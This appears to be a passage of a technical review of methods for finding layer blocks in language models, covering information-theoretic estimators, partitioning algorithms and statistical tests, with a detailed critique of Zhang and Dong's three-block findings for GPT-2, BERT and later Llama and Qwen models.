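Even a real dip would reveal little about blocks as defined here, because the measure describes each layer separately, and two layers can have the same entropy but hold unrelated information. *Surfing the Activation Wave* makes the related point that entropy can help to choose a single layer but does not directly show which layers make a good set.

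### InfoRidge and predictive information

Matrix-based entropy can be extended to two sets of vectors. *The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) uses such an extension in a method called InfoRidge. For each layer, InfoRidge estimates predictive information, the MI between the last token's state and the embedding of the correct next token.

1. Scale every vector to length 1.
2. Compute a similarity score exp(−distance²/2) for every pair of texts, once from their states and once from their target embeddings. This gives two matrices, G and T.
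3. Multiply the two matrices entry by entry, so that two texts count as similar only if both their states and their targets are similar.
4. Divide each of the three matrices by the sum of its diagonal, compute their entropies from the eigenvalues, and combine them as H(G) + H(T) − H(G∘T), where G∘T is the product from step 3.

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2, a small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning tasks, and computed the measure with 50 to 100 examples at a time. Predictive information usually rose through the early layers, peaked in the upper middle and then declined. They call the peak a generalisation ridge and argue that later layers increasingly memorise the training data.

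The table shows their results for GPT-2 small on an arithmetic task. Accuracy is the share of correct answers when the model's prediction comes directly from that layer.

| Layer | Predictive information (nats) | Accuracy, all tests | Accuracy, familiar sequences | Accuracy, new kinds of sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.259 | 19.5% | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| 9 | 0.294 | 20.6% | 0.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 0.330 | 64.3% | 72.9% | 56.9% |
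| 11 | 0.330 | 71.7% | 100.0% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.150 | 70.5% | 100.0% | 41.4% |

The estimate falls by more than half at 11→12, but accuracy barely changes. For familiar sequences, the last layer still determines the answer perfectly. There are 13 possible answers, so if they are equally common, the state must contain ln 13, or 2.56 nats, of information about them. The drop in the estimate therefore can't represent a comparable loss of information about familiar answers. Accuracy on new kinds of sequence falls after layer 10, as the memorisation account predicts, but most of that fall comes at 10→11, where the estimate is flat.

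A change in the geometry of the states could explain the drop. Suppose 13 equally common answers have perpendicular embeddings, and all texts with the same answer have the same state. If states for different answers have a cosine similarity of 0.64, the formula gives 1.09 nats. If the similarity rises to 0.885, it gives 0.50 nats, although the state still determines the answer. These similarities are the averages that Timkey and van Schijndel measured at layers 11 and 12 of the original GPT-2. The fine-tuned model may have different similarities, but the example shows that a rise in similarity alone can halve the estimate.

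Chang and colleagues found the same trend with two other similarity functions, so the choice of function is a less likely cause. But all three functions give higher scores to states that are closer together, so crowding could affect them all. In another test, which doesn't depend on the estimator, they froze the model and trained only one multiplier per layer, which controls how strongly that layer updates the residual stream. Training on unfamiliar kinds of data gave the final layers relatively less weight than training on familiar data did. This supports the view that late layers are more specialised, though not that they form a separate block.

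Two layers may also be equally informative about the next token but differ in everything else, a limitation that predictive information shares with the logit lens.

### Comparing the estimators

All of these methods could be adapted to compare two layers except single-layer entropy, which has no pairwise score. The table describes the likely effects of doing so.

| Estimator | Required choices | Known bias | Effect on apparent blocks |
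|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, then KSG | Tokens, scaling, number of components, separate or joint fit, *k* | PCA lowers the true MI, and the estimate has a ceiling | Layers that keep the same components can form a false block; the ceiling can hide a boundary |
| Plug-in with k-means labels | Tokens, scaling, number of clusters | Clustering lowers the true MI, but sparse counts raise the estimate | A dominant direction can create a block; sparse counts reduce contrast |
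| Plug-in with expert selections | Texts and number of tokens | Sparse counts raise the estimate | Shows blocks in routing, which may not match the hidden states |
| MINE | Critic, length of training, batch size | Too low if the critic learns poorly; varies between runs | A relationship that is hard to learn can look like a boundary |
| InfoNCE | Critic, number of candidates K | Cannot exceed ln K | Strongly related pairs look alike, which can hide a boundary |
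| CLUB | Model of how one layer depends on the other | An upper bound only if the model is accurate | Differences in fit between pairs can create or hide a boundary |
| Single-layer matrix-based entropy | Tokens, scaling | A dominant direction lowers it | A dip can look like a block, but the measure does not compare layers |
| Matrix-based MI | Similarity function and its width, number of examples | Falls when states crowd together | A layer with crowded states can look separate from the rest |

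## Turning a similarity matrix into boundaries

Most rules for turning a similarity matrix into boundaries find blocks in almost any matrix, even one from a network that changes at a constant rate from its first layer to its last. Each boundary they return is therefore only a candidate and needs a separate test.

### Thresholds and peaks

The simplest rule is to place a boundary between two adjacent layers when their similarity is below a threshold. In the six-layer matrix shown earlier, any threshold between 0.42 and 0.92 gives a single boundary, between layers 3 and 4. The threshold also determines the number of blocks, which is one more than the number of boundaries.

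*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) uses a similar rule to divide what it calls a model's reasoning layers into idle and active ones. A layer counts as idle if its cosine similarity to its neighbour exceeds about 95% (layers 23 to 28 in one example), and as active otherwise.

A fixed threshold can create a boundary in a network that has none. Suppose the embedding has length 4 and every layer adds an update of length 2, perpendicular to the current state. The cosine similarity between adjacent states rises smoothly from 0.894 at the first layer to 0.949 at the sixth and 0.953 at the seventh, because the state gets longer and the same size of update changes its direction less. A threshold of 0.95 puts a boundary between layers 6 and 7, and lowering it to 0.94 moves the boundary to between layers 4 and 5.

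Other rules rank the transitions and keep the largest drops as boundaries. Zhang and Dong always keep two, so their rule returns three blocks even if the scores are pure noise.

Lombardo and colleagues also always get three phases, because they plot the similarity of neighbouring layers against depth and look for one breakpoint in each half of the curve. They find the breakpoints with Kneedle, an algorithm that roughly locates where a curve is furthest from the straight line between its ends. Smooth curves have such a point too. For example, y = x² between 0 and 1 is furthest from its line at x = 0.5, where nothing changes abruptly. Lombardo and colleagues note that their breakpoints can move by one to three layers, depending on how many directions they keep when comparing layers.

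*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) scores each layer by its average CKA with several nearby layers and calls the lowest-scoring ones change-point layers. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the representation shifted between layers 8 and 14 on every dataset tested and changed little after layer 15. The agreement across datasets suggests that the shift comes from the model rather than the data, but a shift spread over so many layers could be a gradual transition instead of a boundary.

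### Searching all contiguous partitions

In a network with 13 layer states, only 12 of the 78 pairs are adjacent. A rule that uses the whole matrix divides the layers into contiguous blocks with the most similarity inside blocks and the least between them. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) did this for vision transformers using dynamic programming, which builds the best overall solution from the best solutions to smaller problems.

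Simply adding up the similarities inside blocks favours one huge block, because it contains the most pairs. One remedy is to subtract the average similarity of all pairs, m, from each entry:

Eᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ − m

The corrected entries add up to zero, so if the pairs inside blocks total W, the pairs between blocks total −W. The difference is 2W, so the search only has to maximise W.

The best division of layers 1 to b into k blocks consists of a last block, from some layer a to b, and the best division of layers 1 to a − 1 into k − 1 blocks. The search can therefore work upwards from short stretches of the network:

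```
input: number of layers L, number of blocks K, corrected matrix E

# total corrected similarity inside a block from layer a to layer b
for b = 1 to L:
    score[b][b] = 0
    for a = b-1 down to 1:
        score[a][b] = score[a+1][b] + sum of E[a][j] for j = a+1 to b

# best[k][b]: best total for layers 1 to b in k blocks
set every best[k][b] to minus infinity, then best[0][0] = 0
for k = 1 to K:
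    for b = k to L:
        for a = k to b:
            total = best[k-1][a-1] + score[a][b]
            if total > best[k][b]:
                best[k][b] = total
                start[k][b] = a

# read the blocks back from the last layer
b = L
for k = K down to 1:
    a = start[k][b]
    output block a to b
    b = a - 1
```

With K = 2, the six-layer matrix gives W = 2.06 for a boundary at 3→4 and at most 0.81 for any other. A computer could also check every partition of a network this small, but 80 layers can be divided into six blocks in about 22.5 million ways. For the 80-layer case, the main search needs at most K × L², or 38,400, steps.

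The researcher sets K. Jacobs and colleagues applied their version to DINOv2, a 12-layer vision transformer, using cosine similarities from 10,000 images.

| K | Blocks in DINOv2 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1–7, 8–12 |
| 3 | 1–7, 8–10, 11–12 |
| 4 | 1–4, 5–7, 8–10, 11–12 |

*Deep Model Reassembly* (2022) posed the related problem of dividing each of several networks into K blocks along its depth so that corresponding blocks are as similar as possible across networks.

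### Adding up each row first

Some pruning studies simplify the search by reducing the matrix to one number per layer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *SGLP*, use this approach to choose layers to delete:

1. Compute the CKA between every pair of layers.
2. Add up each row of the matrix, which gives each layer's total similarity to all the layers.
3. Divide the sequence of totals into k segments using Fisher's optimal segmentation, a dynamic programme that minimises the squared differences between the totals and the average of their segment.

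*A Generic Layer Pruning Method for Signal Modulation Recognition Deep Learning Models* (2024) applies the same segmentation to summed CKA scores. In both methods, the researcher chooses k, which Li and colleagues tune by trial and error. Their printed formula compares each layer's total with the average over all layers instead of the average over its segment. This is probably a misprint, because it would give every partition the same value.

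Summing each row loses the information about which layers resemble each other. In the six-layer matrix, the row totals are 3.74, 3.86, 3.93, 3.98, 3.87 and 3.72. Layers 3 and 4 have similar totals because each closely resembles the other layers in its own half of the network, but the totals don't show that the halves are different. With two segments, Fisher's method places the boundary between layers 5 and 6, and ranks the real boundary, between layers 3 and 4, last of the five options.

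Grouping layers by their total similarity to the other layers can also create blocks where the network has none. In a network that changes steadily from layer to layer, the middle layers have higher totals because they are closer to the others on average. For 13 states from such a network and three segments, Fisher's method gives an early block of two, a middle block of nine and a late block of two. These segments may still be useful for pruning, but they are poor evidence of boundaries.

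### Merging neighbouring layers

Clustering with a contiguity constraint starts with each layer as its own block, then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring blocks with the highest average similarity between their layers. Without the constraint, it could group layers 2 and 9 but leave out the layers between them.

In the six-layer matrix, the algorithm first joins layers 4 and 5 at a similarity of 0.94, then layers 2 and 3 at 0.93. Layer 6 then joins layers 4 and 5 at 0.905, and layer 1 joins layers 2 and 3 at 0.90. The final merge would combine layers 1–3 with layers 4–6 at only 0.34. The researcher either stops at a chosen number of blocks or looks for a large drop in similarity, such as the one from 0.90 to 0.34.

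The method is fast, but it can't undo an early merge. In a network that changes steadily from layer to layer, all adjacent pairs start out equally similar, so sampling noise determines which layers merge first and where the block boundaries fall.

### Combining several signals

A weighted vote, such as Zhang and Dong's, adds up several signals of change at each transition and applies a peak rule to the result. The weights reflect each signal's relative influence only if the signals are on comparable scales. In GPT-2, the mean attention span rises from 12.5 to 36.2 token positions over 12 transitions, or about 2 per transition, while a probe's accuracy can't change by more than 1. The published algorithm lists no rescaling step, and without one, attention span would have much more influence than its weight suggests.

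A later version, *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Xu, 2025), doesn't fix the number of boundaries in advance. It keeps every peak that is at least three layers from the next and has a prominence above 0.3. Prominence measures how far a peak rises above the dips that separate it from higher peaks. This rule can return any number of blocks, including one, but noise can still affect the result. The signals are normalised first, and if that means scaling each to run from 0 to 1, tiny fluctuations in a nearly flat signal become as tall as real jumps.

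Agreement between signals is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because attention span, probe accuracy and similarity to the input can all drift with depth. Zhang and Dong sort GPT-2's layers by attention span into three groups (below 15, between 15 and 30, and above 30), but two cut-offs on any steadily rising quantity produce three contiguous blocks.

### Choosing the number of blocks

Statisticians have long faced the same problem in time series, where change-point methods look for moments at which the behaviour of a series shifts. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), which applies these methods to training checkpoints, not layers, describes the general approach. The algorithm chooses breakpoints that minimise

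C(segment 1) + C(segment 2) + … + penalty × number of segments

where C measures how badly a simple model fits each segment. The penalty is optional. Without it, more segments always fit at least as well, so the researcher has to fix their number. Fisher's segmentation is a method of this kind, and studies of layers seem to have mostly fixed the number.

*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study from outside AI interpretability, tracked the monthly mix of topics in Reddit discussions about AI in education. PELT, which penalises each added breakpoint, found none at any setting tried. Two other algorithms, which take the number of breakpoints as an input, returned as many as requested, from one to five. The study adopted two breakpoints, giving three phases, but described the change as gradual. Each larger solution kept all the breakpoints from the smaller ones, as in DINOv2, so a boundary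 that persists as K increases is not necessarily abrupt.

PELT found no breakpoints, but that isn't conclusive either. The lowest penalty was 5, and squared differences between topic proportions are usually small fractions. Unless the study rescaled the proportions, adding a breakpoint could probably never have improved the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. For layers, a researcher could simulate networks that change gradually from layer to layer and choose a penalty at which PELT rarely finds a boundary in them.

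Jacobs and colleagues also compared values of K by how well a simpler network could reproduce the original. They replaced each block with a single layer applied repeatedly and trained the resulting network to copy DINOv2's activations. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 81.2% with two blocks, 83.0% with three and 83.2% with four, compared with 84.5% for DINOv2 itself. The fourth block added only 0.2 percentage points, which is a practical reason to stop at three.

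This does not show that the boundaries are in the right places. In a smaller test on another image dataset, their partitions often did more than one standard deviation better than the average of ten random ones. That margin is modest, because about one random partition in six would do as well if the random results follow a normal distribution.

### Blocks from gradual change

Suppose a network has 13 layer states and similarity falls linearly with distance, by 6.37% of its starting value for each layer of separation:

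s(d) = 1 − 0.0637d

Every transition is the same, so there are no boundaries. The next example splits the states into blocks of five, four and four, and leaves out the diagonal.

| | Pairs | Average distance | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within blocks | 22 | 1.82 | 0.884 |
| Between blocks | 56 | 5.79 | 0.631 |

Within-block similarity is 40% higher than between-block similarity, which is about the same contrast that Zhang and Dong report for BERT. A 3-6-4 split gives 38%. All 66 ways of dividing the 13 states into three contiguous blocks give contrasts between 24% and 40%.

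The dynamic programme doesn't solve this problem. With K = 2, it splits the 13 states into blocks of six and seven, which scores higher than leaving the network whole. A cut near the middle scores highest because it puts the most distant pairs in different blocks.

The contrast can be much larger in a KL matrix. If each layer shifts the mean of a Gaussian by the same amount in the same direction, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between layers. In the 5-4-4 split, the average KL between blocks is then almost ten times the average within blocks, even though there is again no boundary.

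Blocks also fit gradual change well when a researcher measures one quantity per layer, such as attention span. If the quantity rises in a straight line over 13 states, two flat steps explain 75% of its variation and three explain 89%. These high percentages are not strong support for blocks, because a straight line explains 100%.

### The largest of many jumps

Choosing the largest jump and then testing it as if it had been the only candidate overstates the evidence. Suppose the sizes of the jumps at 12 transitions are independent and normally distributed. Each has a 2.3% chance of lying more than two standard deviations above the average (Z > 2). The chance that at least one does is:

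1 − (1 − 0.0228)¹² = 0.24

A researcher who tests only the largest jump would therefore find Z > 2 in about a quarter of networks without boundaries. A Z threshold of about 2.63 for the largest of the 12 jumps would keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%.

Zhang and Dong report Z > 2 and p < 0.01 for the KL jumps at their boundaries, but they do not mention correcting for the number of transitions searched. Their four models have 42 transitions in total, so the probability of at least one jump with Z > 2 by chance alone would be 62%. The probability of two in a single 12-transition model would be about 3%.

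These figures are only a guide, because neighbouring jumps share a layer and so are not independent. A boundary also needs to stand out from the normal variation between transitions. If the standard deviation used in Z reflects only how much a jump varies between samples of texts, almost any difference between transitions becomes significant with enough texts.

### Comparing pairs at the same distance

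The simplest way to allow for gradual change is to compare pairs of layers that are equally far apart. For each distance d, the researcher subtracts the average similarity of pairs that cross a boundary from that of pairs that don't:

Δ(d) = average within blocks at distance d − average between blocks at distance d

In the gradual example, Δ is zero at every distance. In the six-layer matrix, Δ is 0.51 at both distance 1 (0.93 − 0.42) and distance 2 (0.885 − 0.375), so the boundary remains.

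The comparison uses only distances that occur both within and between blocks. In a 5-4-4 split, states in the same block are at most four apart, so 36 of the 56 between-block pairs have no within-block pair at the same distance and have to be left out. These are the most distant pairs, which contribute most to the misleading 40%.

To apply the same correction in the dynamic programme, the researcher can subtract the average for each distance instead of the average for the whole matrix. Every partition of the gradual network then scores zero. In the six-layer matrix, the boundary at 3→4 scores 0.92 and all the others score below zero.

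### Choosing on one half of the texts and testing on the other

To correct for the search, a researcher can choose the boundary using half of the texts and measure the drop there using the other half. Suppose all 12 transitions have a true drop in similarity of 0.064, and each measurement has sampling noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest drop in the first half of the texts will average 0.080. In the second half, the drop at the same transition will average 0.064, the true value. As with resampling, all the texts from one document should stay in the same half.

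This removes the advantage of picking the luckiest transition, but not the effect of gradual change. The 5-4-4 split would show the same 40% contrast on new texts, so the second half also needs the equal-distance comparison.

The test is stronger if it also uses a different kind of evidence. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found a boundary at layer 6 in a matrix of symmetric KL divergences, and compared it with the effects of skipping and repeating layers.

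### Comparing a boundary with a smooth curve

Even equal-distance comparisons can mislead if the rate of change varies with depth. Suppose similarity falls by these percentages of its starting value at the 12 transitions:

2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 9, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2

The network changes gradually throughout, and fastest in the middle. A boundary at the sixth transition still seems to pass the comparison at distance 1, because similarity is 0.91 across it and averages 0.95 across the other transitions. Using the two highest peaks as boundaries gives blocks of six, one and six layers.

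A better test asks whether adding a boundary improves on a smooth curve. If cₜ is the loss of similarity at transition t, the similarity of layers i and j is:

sᵢⱼ = 1 − (cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁ + … + cⱼ₋₁)

In the smooth model, the losses follow a simple curve, such as a parabola. The boundary model adds an extra loss b at one transition, which lowers the similarity of every pair that crosses it. The researcher then follows four steps:

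1. Fit both models to half of the texts, trying the extra loss at every transition and keeping the best.
2. Check on the other half whether the boundary model predicts the similarities better.
3. Simulate many networks from the smooth model, with as much irregularity between transitions as the real one shows away from the candidate boundary.
4. Repeat the whole search on each simulated network and count how often its best b is at least as large as the real one.

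Each simulation repeats the search for a boundary, so the comparison accounts for that search. If 20% of the simulated smooth networks produce an equally large b, the drop is weak evidence of a boundary, even if it looks sharp in a heatmap. A stiff curve can make an ordinary bend look like a boundary, and a very flexible one can hide a real jump. Reporting b for several curves would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of curve.

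## The three-block result and its later revision

Zhang and Dong claim that GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and T5 each have three blocks of layers, and that several independent measurements agree on the boundaries. Their paper omits settings that affect the result, and some of its numbers are inconsistent with each other. When they and a third author later searched eight newer models for block boundaries, they could not locate most of them precisely.

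The figures for the four original models come from the first version of the paper, dated 24 May 2025. A second version appeared on 13 October 2025 under a new title, *Multi-Scale Manifold Alignment for Interpreting Large Language Models*.

### Blocks in four models

Zhang and Dong measured four things in each model:

- KL divergence between layers.
- MI between layers, using a kNN estimator after PCA.
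- Attention span, the average distance between a token and the tokens it draws on.
- The accuracy of probes at each layer. Some predicted parts of speech and grammatical links between words, others predicted whether one sentence or paragraph followed another, and a third group predicted topic and genre.

The resulting blocks are:

| Model | Local | Intermediate | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0–2 | 3–8 | 9–12 |
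| BERT | 0–4 | 5–8 | 9–12 |
| RoBERTa | 0–4 | 5–8 | 9–12 |
| T5 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 |

GPT-2's KL divergence jumps to 19.6 between layers 2 and 3 and to 17.9 between layers 8 and 9, and BERT's MI is about 40% higher within blocks than between them. As shown above, uneven growth of the residual stream could explain GPT-2's jumps, and steady change from layer to layer could explain BERT's higher MI within blocks. The KL evidence for blocks is also strongest in GPT-2, while the MI evidence is strongest in BERT. Zhang and Dong describe GPT-2's MI estimates as noisier than BERT's, though consistent with its KL blocks.

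The attention results look much like a steady trend. In GPT-2, a straight line between the first and last attention spans would cross Zhang and Dong's cut-off of 15 token positions between layers 1 and 2, and their cut-off of 30 between layers 8 and 9. A steady rise would therefore put the second boundary exactly where they put it, and the first only one layer earlier. They call the rise in BERT and RoBERTa smooth.

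Attention entropy, which is high when a token spreads its attention evenly over many others, drops sharply at layer 7 of GPT-2, inside the intermediate block. It has no weight in the vote that sets the block boundaries, so this drop did not affect where they were placed.

The probes offer more direct evidence that layers have different functions. In BERT, the word-level probes do well in layers 0 to 4, the sentence-level probes peak in layers 5 to 8, and topic classification exceeds 82% accuracy in layers 9 to 12. But the word-level score (F1, where 1 is perfect) rises from 0.18 to 0.77 within the local block, an average of 0.15 per transition, so by this measure the layers in that block differ greatly. A gradual shift from words to topics, with no boundaries between blocks, could also produce the three peaks in this order.

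In GPT-2, the word-level score is about 0.99, but accuracy on the document-level tasks is only about 53%. Zhang and Dong attribute this to GPT-2 being trained to predict the next token. Even so, the "global" label has less support in GPT-2 than in BERT.

### Missing settings and conflicting weights

Zhang and Dong do not give the number of neighbours, *k*, for their MI estimates or name a KL estimator. They list their methods only as "KL divergence, mutual information (k-NN, PCA to 50D)", so it is unclear whether the nearest-neighbour method and the PCA apply to both measures. They also do not say whether each sample was a token or an average over a text, or whether they fitted PCA to each layer separately.

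These omissions make the 40% figure hard to interpret, because Zhang and Dong report only a ratio. Averages of 1.4 nats within blocks and 1.0 between them would fit it, and so would 8.4 and 6.0. If Zhang and Dong used the first version of the KSG estimator, an average of 8.4 nats would be close to the estimator's maximum at k = 3 and above it at k = 10.

The weights for combining the signals also differ between the text and the published algorithm:

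| | Attention | MI | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Algorithm | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The difference in weights could move a block boundary. Suppose two transitions have the same attention score of 0.5. The first scores 0.9 on MI and 0.2 on probes, and the second scores 0.2 on MI and 0.9 on probes. The second has the higher combined score, 0.60 to 0.46, with the weights in the text, but the first is higher by the same margin with the weights in the algorithm.

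The algorithm also adds a term for the change in MI at each layer without defining it. MI is a table of values for pairs of layers, so there are several ways to reduce it to one number per transition. The term's sign also matters, because a boundary should appear as a drop in MI, but if the term is the later value minus the earlier one, a drop lowers the boundary score. The vote does not use KL divergence under either set of weights.

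### Model sizes and layer numbers

The model sizes in the paper belong to larger versions of these models than the layer numbers suggest.

| Model | Parameters listed | Layers at that size | Last layer in the results | Usual size with that many layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 48 | 12 | 124 million |
| BERT | 340 million | 24 | 12 | 110 million |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 24 | 12 | 125 million |
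| T5 | 11 billion | 24 in the encoder, 24 in the decoder | 6 | 60 million |

The simplest explanation is that Zhang and Dong analysed the small versions but listed the sizes of the large ones. They could also have sampled every fourth layer of the large GPT-2 and T5 and every second layer of the large BERT and RoBERTa, which would give the same layer numbers. But a boundary at 2→3 would then mean a change between layers 8 and 12 of a 48-layer model. They describe T5 as having six layers, which favours the first explanation.

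Some of the layer numbers are also inconsistent. A 12-layer model has 13 hidden states, numbered 0 to 12, if 0 is the embedding. But the embedding has no attention, so the model has only 12 attention spans, and Zhang and Dong report spans for both layer 0 and layer 12. If the two numbering schemes differ by one, signals that seem to agree on the 2→3 transition may be from neighbouring transitions.

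The percentages given for each block don't always match the layer ranges either. The paper lists GPT-2's global block as 25% of the model, but layers 9 to 12 are four of the 13 states, or 31%. It lists T5's layers 5 and 6 as 17%, but they are two of seven states, or 29%. T5 has separate encoder and decoder stacks, and it is unclear from the table which one the figures describe. These problems make the analysis harder to repeat, but they don't show that the boundaries are wrong.

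### The 20,000 texts

GPT-2 generated a third of the samples, though the main text does not mention this. According to the appendix, Zhang and Dong prompted it with 68 academic fields and filtered the output by hand. This gave about 98 samples per prompt, so many probably share a topic and vocabulary. GPT-2 may also process its own output differently from human writing.

The Brown samples probably overlap, unless the listed lengths are wrong. The paper lists 6,667 samples with an average length of 293.5 tokens, or 1.96 million tokens in total, but the whole Brown corpus has about a million words. Tokenisers split some words into several tokens, but this would not normally double the count for ordinary English.

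Such overlap would tend to raise the MI estimates for every pair of layers, so it wouldn't necessarily create a boundary. But any test that treats the samples as 20,000 independent texts would understate the uncertainty.

### Significance of the KL jumps

Zhang and Dong report that all the KL jumps have Z > 2.0 and p < 0.01, but the first condition does not imply the second. With a normal distribution, Z = 2 gives p = 0.023 in a one-sided test and 0.046 in a two-sided one. For p < 0.01, Z must exceed 2.33 in a one-sided test or 2.58 in a two-sided one. The actual Z values may be high enough, but the paper gives only the thresholds.

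The meaning of Z is also unclear. If it compares each jump with all 12 transitions in GPT-2, two jumps cannot both have very high values, because each of them raises the standard deviation. The most favourable case is two equally large jumps and ten equally small ones:

Z = √(10/2) = 2.24

This is the highest value that both jumps can reach, and it gives a one-sided p of about 0.013. Both boundaries could therefore pass Z > 2, but they could not both reach p < 0.01.

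Zhang and Dong may instead have measured the variation between texts or repeated runs, but then a high Z would not show that a jump is unusual for the network. Under either reading, Z does not correct for picking out the largest jumps first.

### KL and MI in the alignment experiment

A separate experiment in the same paper gives very different values. For each text, Zhang and Dong combined the layers of each block into one vector. They then trained functions to map the global vector to the intermediate one and the intermediate vector to the local one. The training objective rewarded a small distance between the mapped vector and its target, high MI between a vector and its mapped version, and low curvature.

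For GPT-2 without this training, the KL divergence is 6,955 between the global and intermediate blocks and about 15,000 between the intermediate and local blocks. These values are hundreds of times as large as the jumps between neighbouring layers. Both sets of values can be correct, because the two experiments compare different vectors and KL can grow quickly with distance. But without a named estimator, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the network and how much from the calculation.

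The MI values seem too low. For this experiment, Zhang and Dong used the critic-based estimator MINE. Before alignment, MI between the global and intermediate blocks is 0.23 in GPT-2 and 0.06 in BERT. If the experiment used the same corpus, two blocks that encoded only whether a text came from Brown, Reuters or GPT-2 would already share ln 3, or 1.1 nats.

Zhang and Dong also report a distance correlation of 0.87 between the same two blocks in BERT, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 is the maximum. For a single pair of Gaussian variables, an MI of 0.06 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only 0.34. Distance correlation can be too high when vectors have many coordinates and few samples are used, which may explain part of the mismatch. Another likely cause is an undertrained critic, which would make the MI too low.

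Alignment reduced GPT-2's two KL values to 33 and 35. In BERT, the value between the global and intermediate blocks fell from 403 to 0.51. This shows that training can bring the vectors from different blocks closer together, but not that the blocks are natural units, because Zhang and Dong did not try the procedure on other groups of layers.

### Stability across runs

Zhang and Dong say that the standard deviation of their boundaries is less than half a layer when they change the dataset, vary the length of the texts or add noise. They repeated every experiment five times. If a boundary falls one layer away from the others in just one of five runs, the standard deviation is already about 0.4 or 0.45, depending on the formula, so each boundary must have fallen at the same transition in nearly all the runs.

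This is good evidence that the procedure is repeatable if the claim holds for each model and boundary separately, but Zhang and Dong report only the overall threshold. A biased procedure can also be just as repeatable, because the same cut-offs will divide a smooth trend in much the same places each time.

Stability across text lengths is more surprising, because shorter texts limit how long attention spans can be. If halving the length also halved every span, GPT-2's highest value would fall from 36.2 to 18.1, no layer would pass the cut-off of 30, and the global block would disappear. The vote may be more stable because it uses changes in span rather than these cut-offs. The text lengths may also have varied too little to affect the result.

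### Perturbing the blocks

Zhang and Dong tested whether the blocks have different functions by altering the hidden states in one block at a time and measuring the model's output. They shifted the states by a fixed vector, scaled them up or down, added Gaussian noise, or changed the attention weights. They repeated each combination of model, block and intervention 30 times.

They predicted that the local block would control word choice, the intermediate block sentence structure, and the global block the coherence of the whole text. The significant effects on lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) in GPT-2 do not fit this prediction well. Cliff's delta in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen altered output scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, minus the chance that it scores lower.

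| Block | Intervention | Median change in lexical diversity | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Scale up | +7.3% | 0.34 |
| Local | Scale down | +5.6% | 0.28 |
| Intermediate | Shift | +6.6% | 0.32 |
| Intermediate | Scale down | +5.8% | 0.21 |
| Intermediate | Change attention | +4.6% | 0.20 |
| Global | Scale up | +7.4% | 0.23 |
| Global | Scale down | +6.8% | 0.27 |

The local block has the largest delta, but the global block has the largest median change. Scaling a block up and scaling it down both increase diversity. A general response to disturbance would explain this more easily than a special role for the local layers in choosing words.

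The coherence results are no clearer. Scaling up the global block lowers coherence (delta −0.24), but so does shifting or scaling down the local block (delta −0.18 for each). The median change is zero in all three cases. Altering the intermediate block's attention weights has the largest effect on sentiment, lowering it by 80%, while scaling up the local block lowers it by 72%.

Sentence structure fits the prediction better, because only the intermediate block significantly affects it in GPT-2. Scaling up that block increases the number of sentences by 25%, shortens the average sentence by 19%, and reduces the maximum depth of the grammatical structure by 11%. These three findings are related, because 25% more sentences in a text of the same length make the average sentence 20% shorter, and shorter sentences usually have simpler structures.

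This result still suggests that the intermediate layers affect sentences differently from the others. It does not show where the intermediate block starts or ends, because removing layer 3 from the block or adding layer 9 might give the same result. The intermediate block also has six layers, while the other two have three and four, so altering all of its layers would be a larger intervention. Zhang and Dong do not state how strong the changes were.

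The number of tests is another concern. The table of significant effects covers three models: GPT-2, BERT and XLM-R, a multilingual model for which the paper reports no boundaries. Three blocks, five interventions (counting scaling up and down separately) and six output measures make at least 270 tests across the three models. About 13 or 14 of these would give p < 0.05 by chance alone. The table lists 22, 16 of them for GPT-2.

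Zhang and Dong say they corrected for this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The lowest p-value in the table is 0.003. The 22 effects are significant if the printed p-values are already corrected, but if they are uncorrected, none would remain significant after the standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction over 270 tests.

### Eight Llama and Qwen models

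Zhang and Dong (2025) proposed the same three levels in *Multi-Scale Probabilistic Generation Theory*, a companion paper from the same month as the first study. They looked for boundaries using attention-span thresholds and MI between layers. The current version of the paper, *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, covers eight Llama and Qwen models and is the source of the peak-prominence rule described above.

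The revision no longer measures MI between layers. Zhang, Dong and Xu state that MI is "not directly estimable at LLM scale". They instead use CKA (a score of how well two layers agree on which inputs are similar), probe accuracy, and the divergence between attention patterns.

The reason given for dropping MI also casts doubt on the earlier estimates. Newer models have wider hidden states, but PCA would reduce those to 50 dimensions too, so a kNN estimator would have much the same sampling problem in Llama as in GPT-2, given the same number of texts. Larger models take more compute to run and have more pairs of layers, but the sampling problem was already present in the 2025 study.

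The revised paper reports much more about uncertainty than the first version did, and most of it is evidence against precise boundaries. In seven of the eight models, the bootstrap intervals are between 17 and 60 layers wide. An interval of 17 layers covers more than half of a 32-layer model, and one of 60 layers covers three quarters of an 80-layer model such as Llama-3-70B. If the bootstrap placed the boundary at random among that model's 79 transitions, the middle 95% of positions would span about 75 layers.

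The three signals also often give different boundaries. On average, they differ by 6 layers at the first boundary and 16 at the second. Two transitions picked at random would be about 11 layers apart in a 32-layer model and 27 in an 80-layer one. The agreement on the first boundary is therefore probably better than chance, but the evidence for agreement on the second is weak. Zhang and Dong had reported that attention, MI and probes gave consistent boundaries in their study of the four older models.

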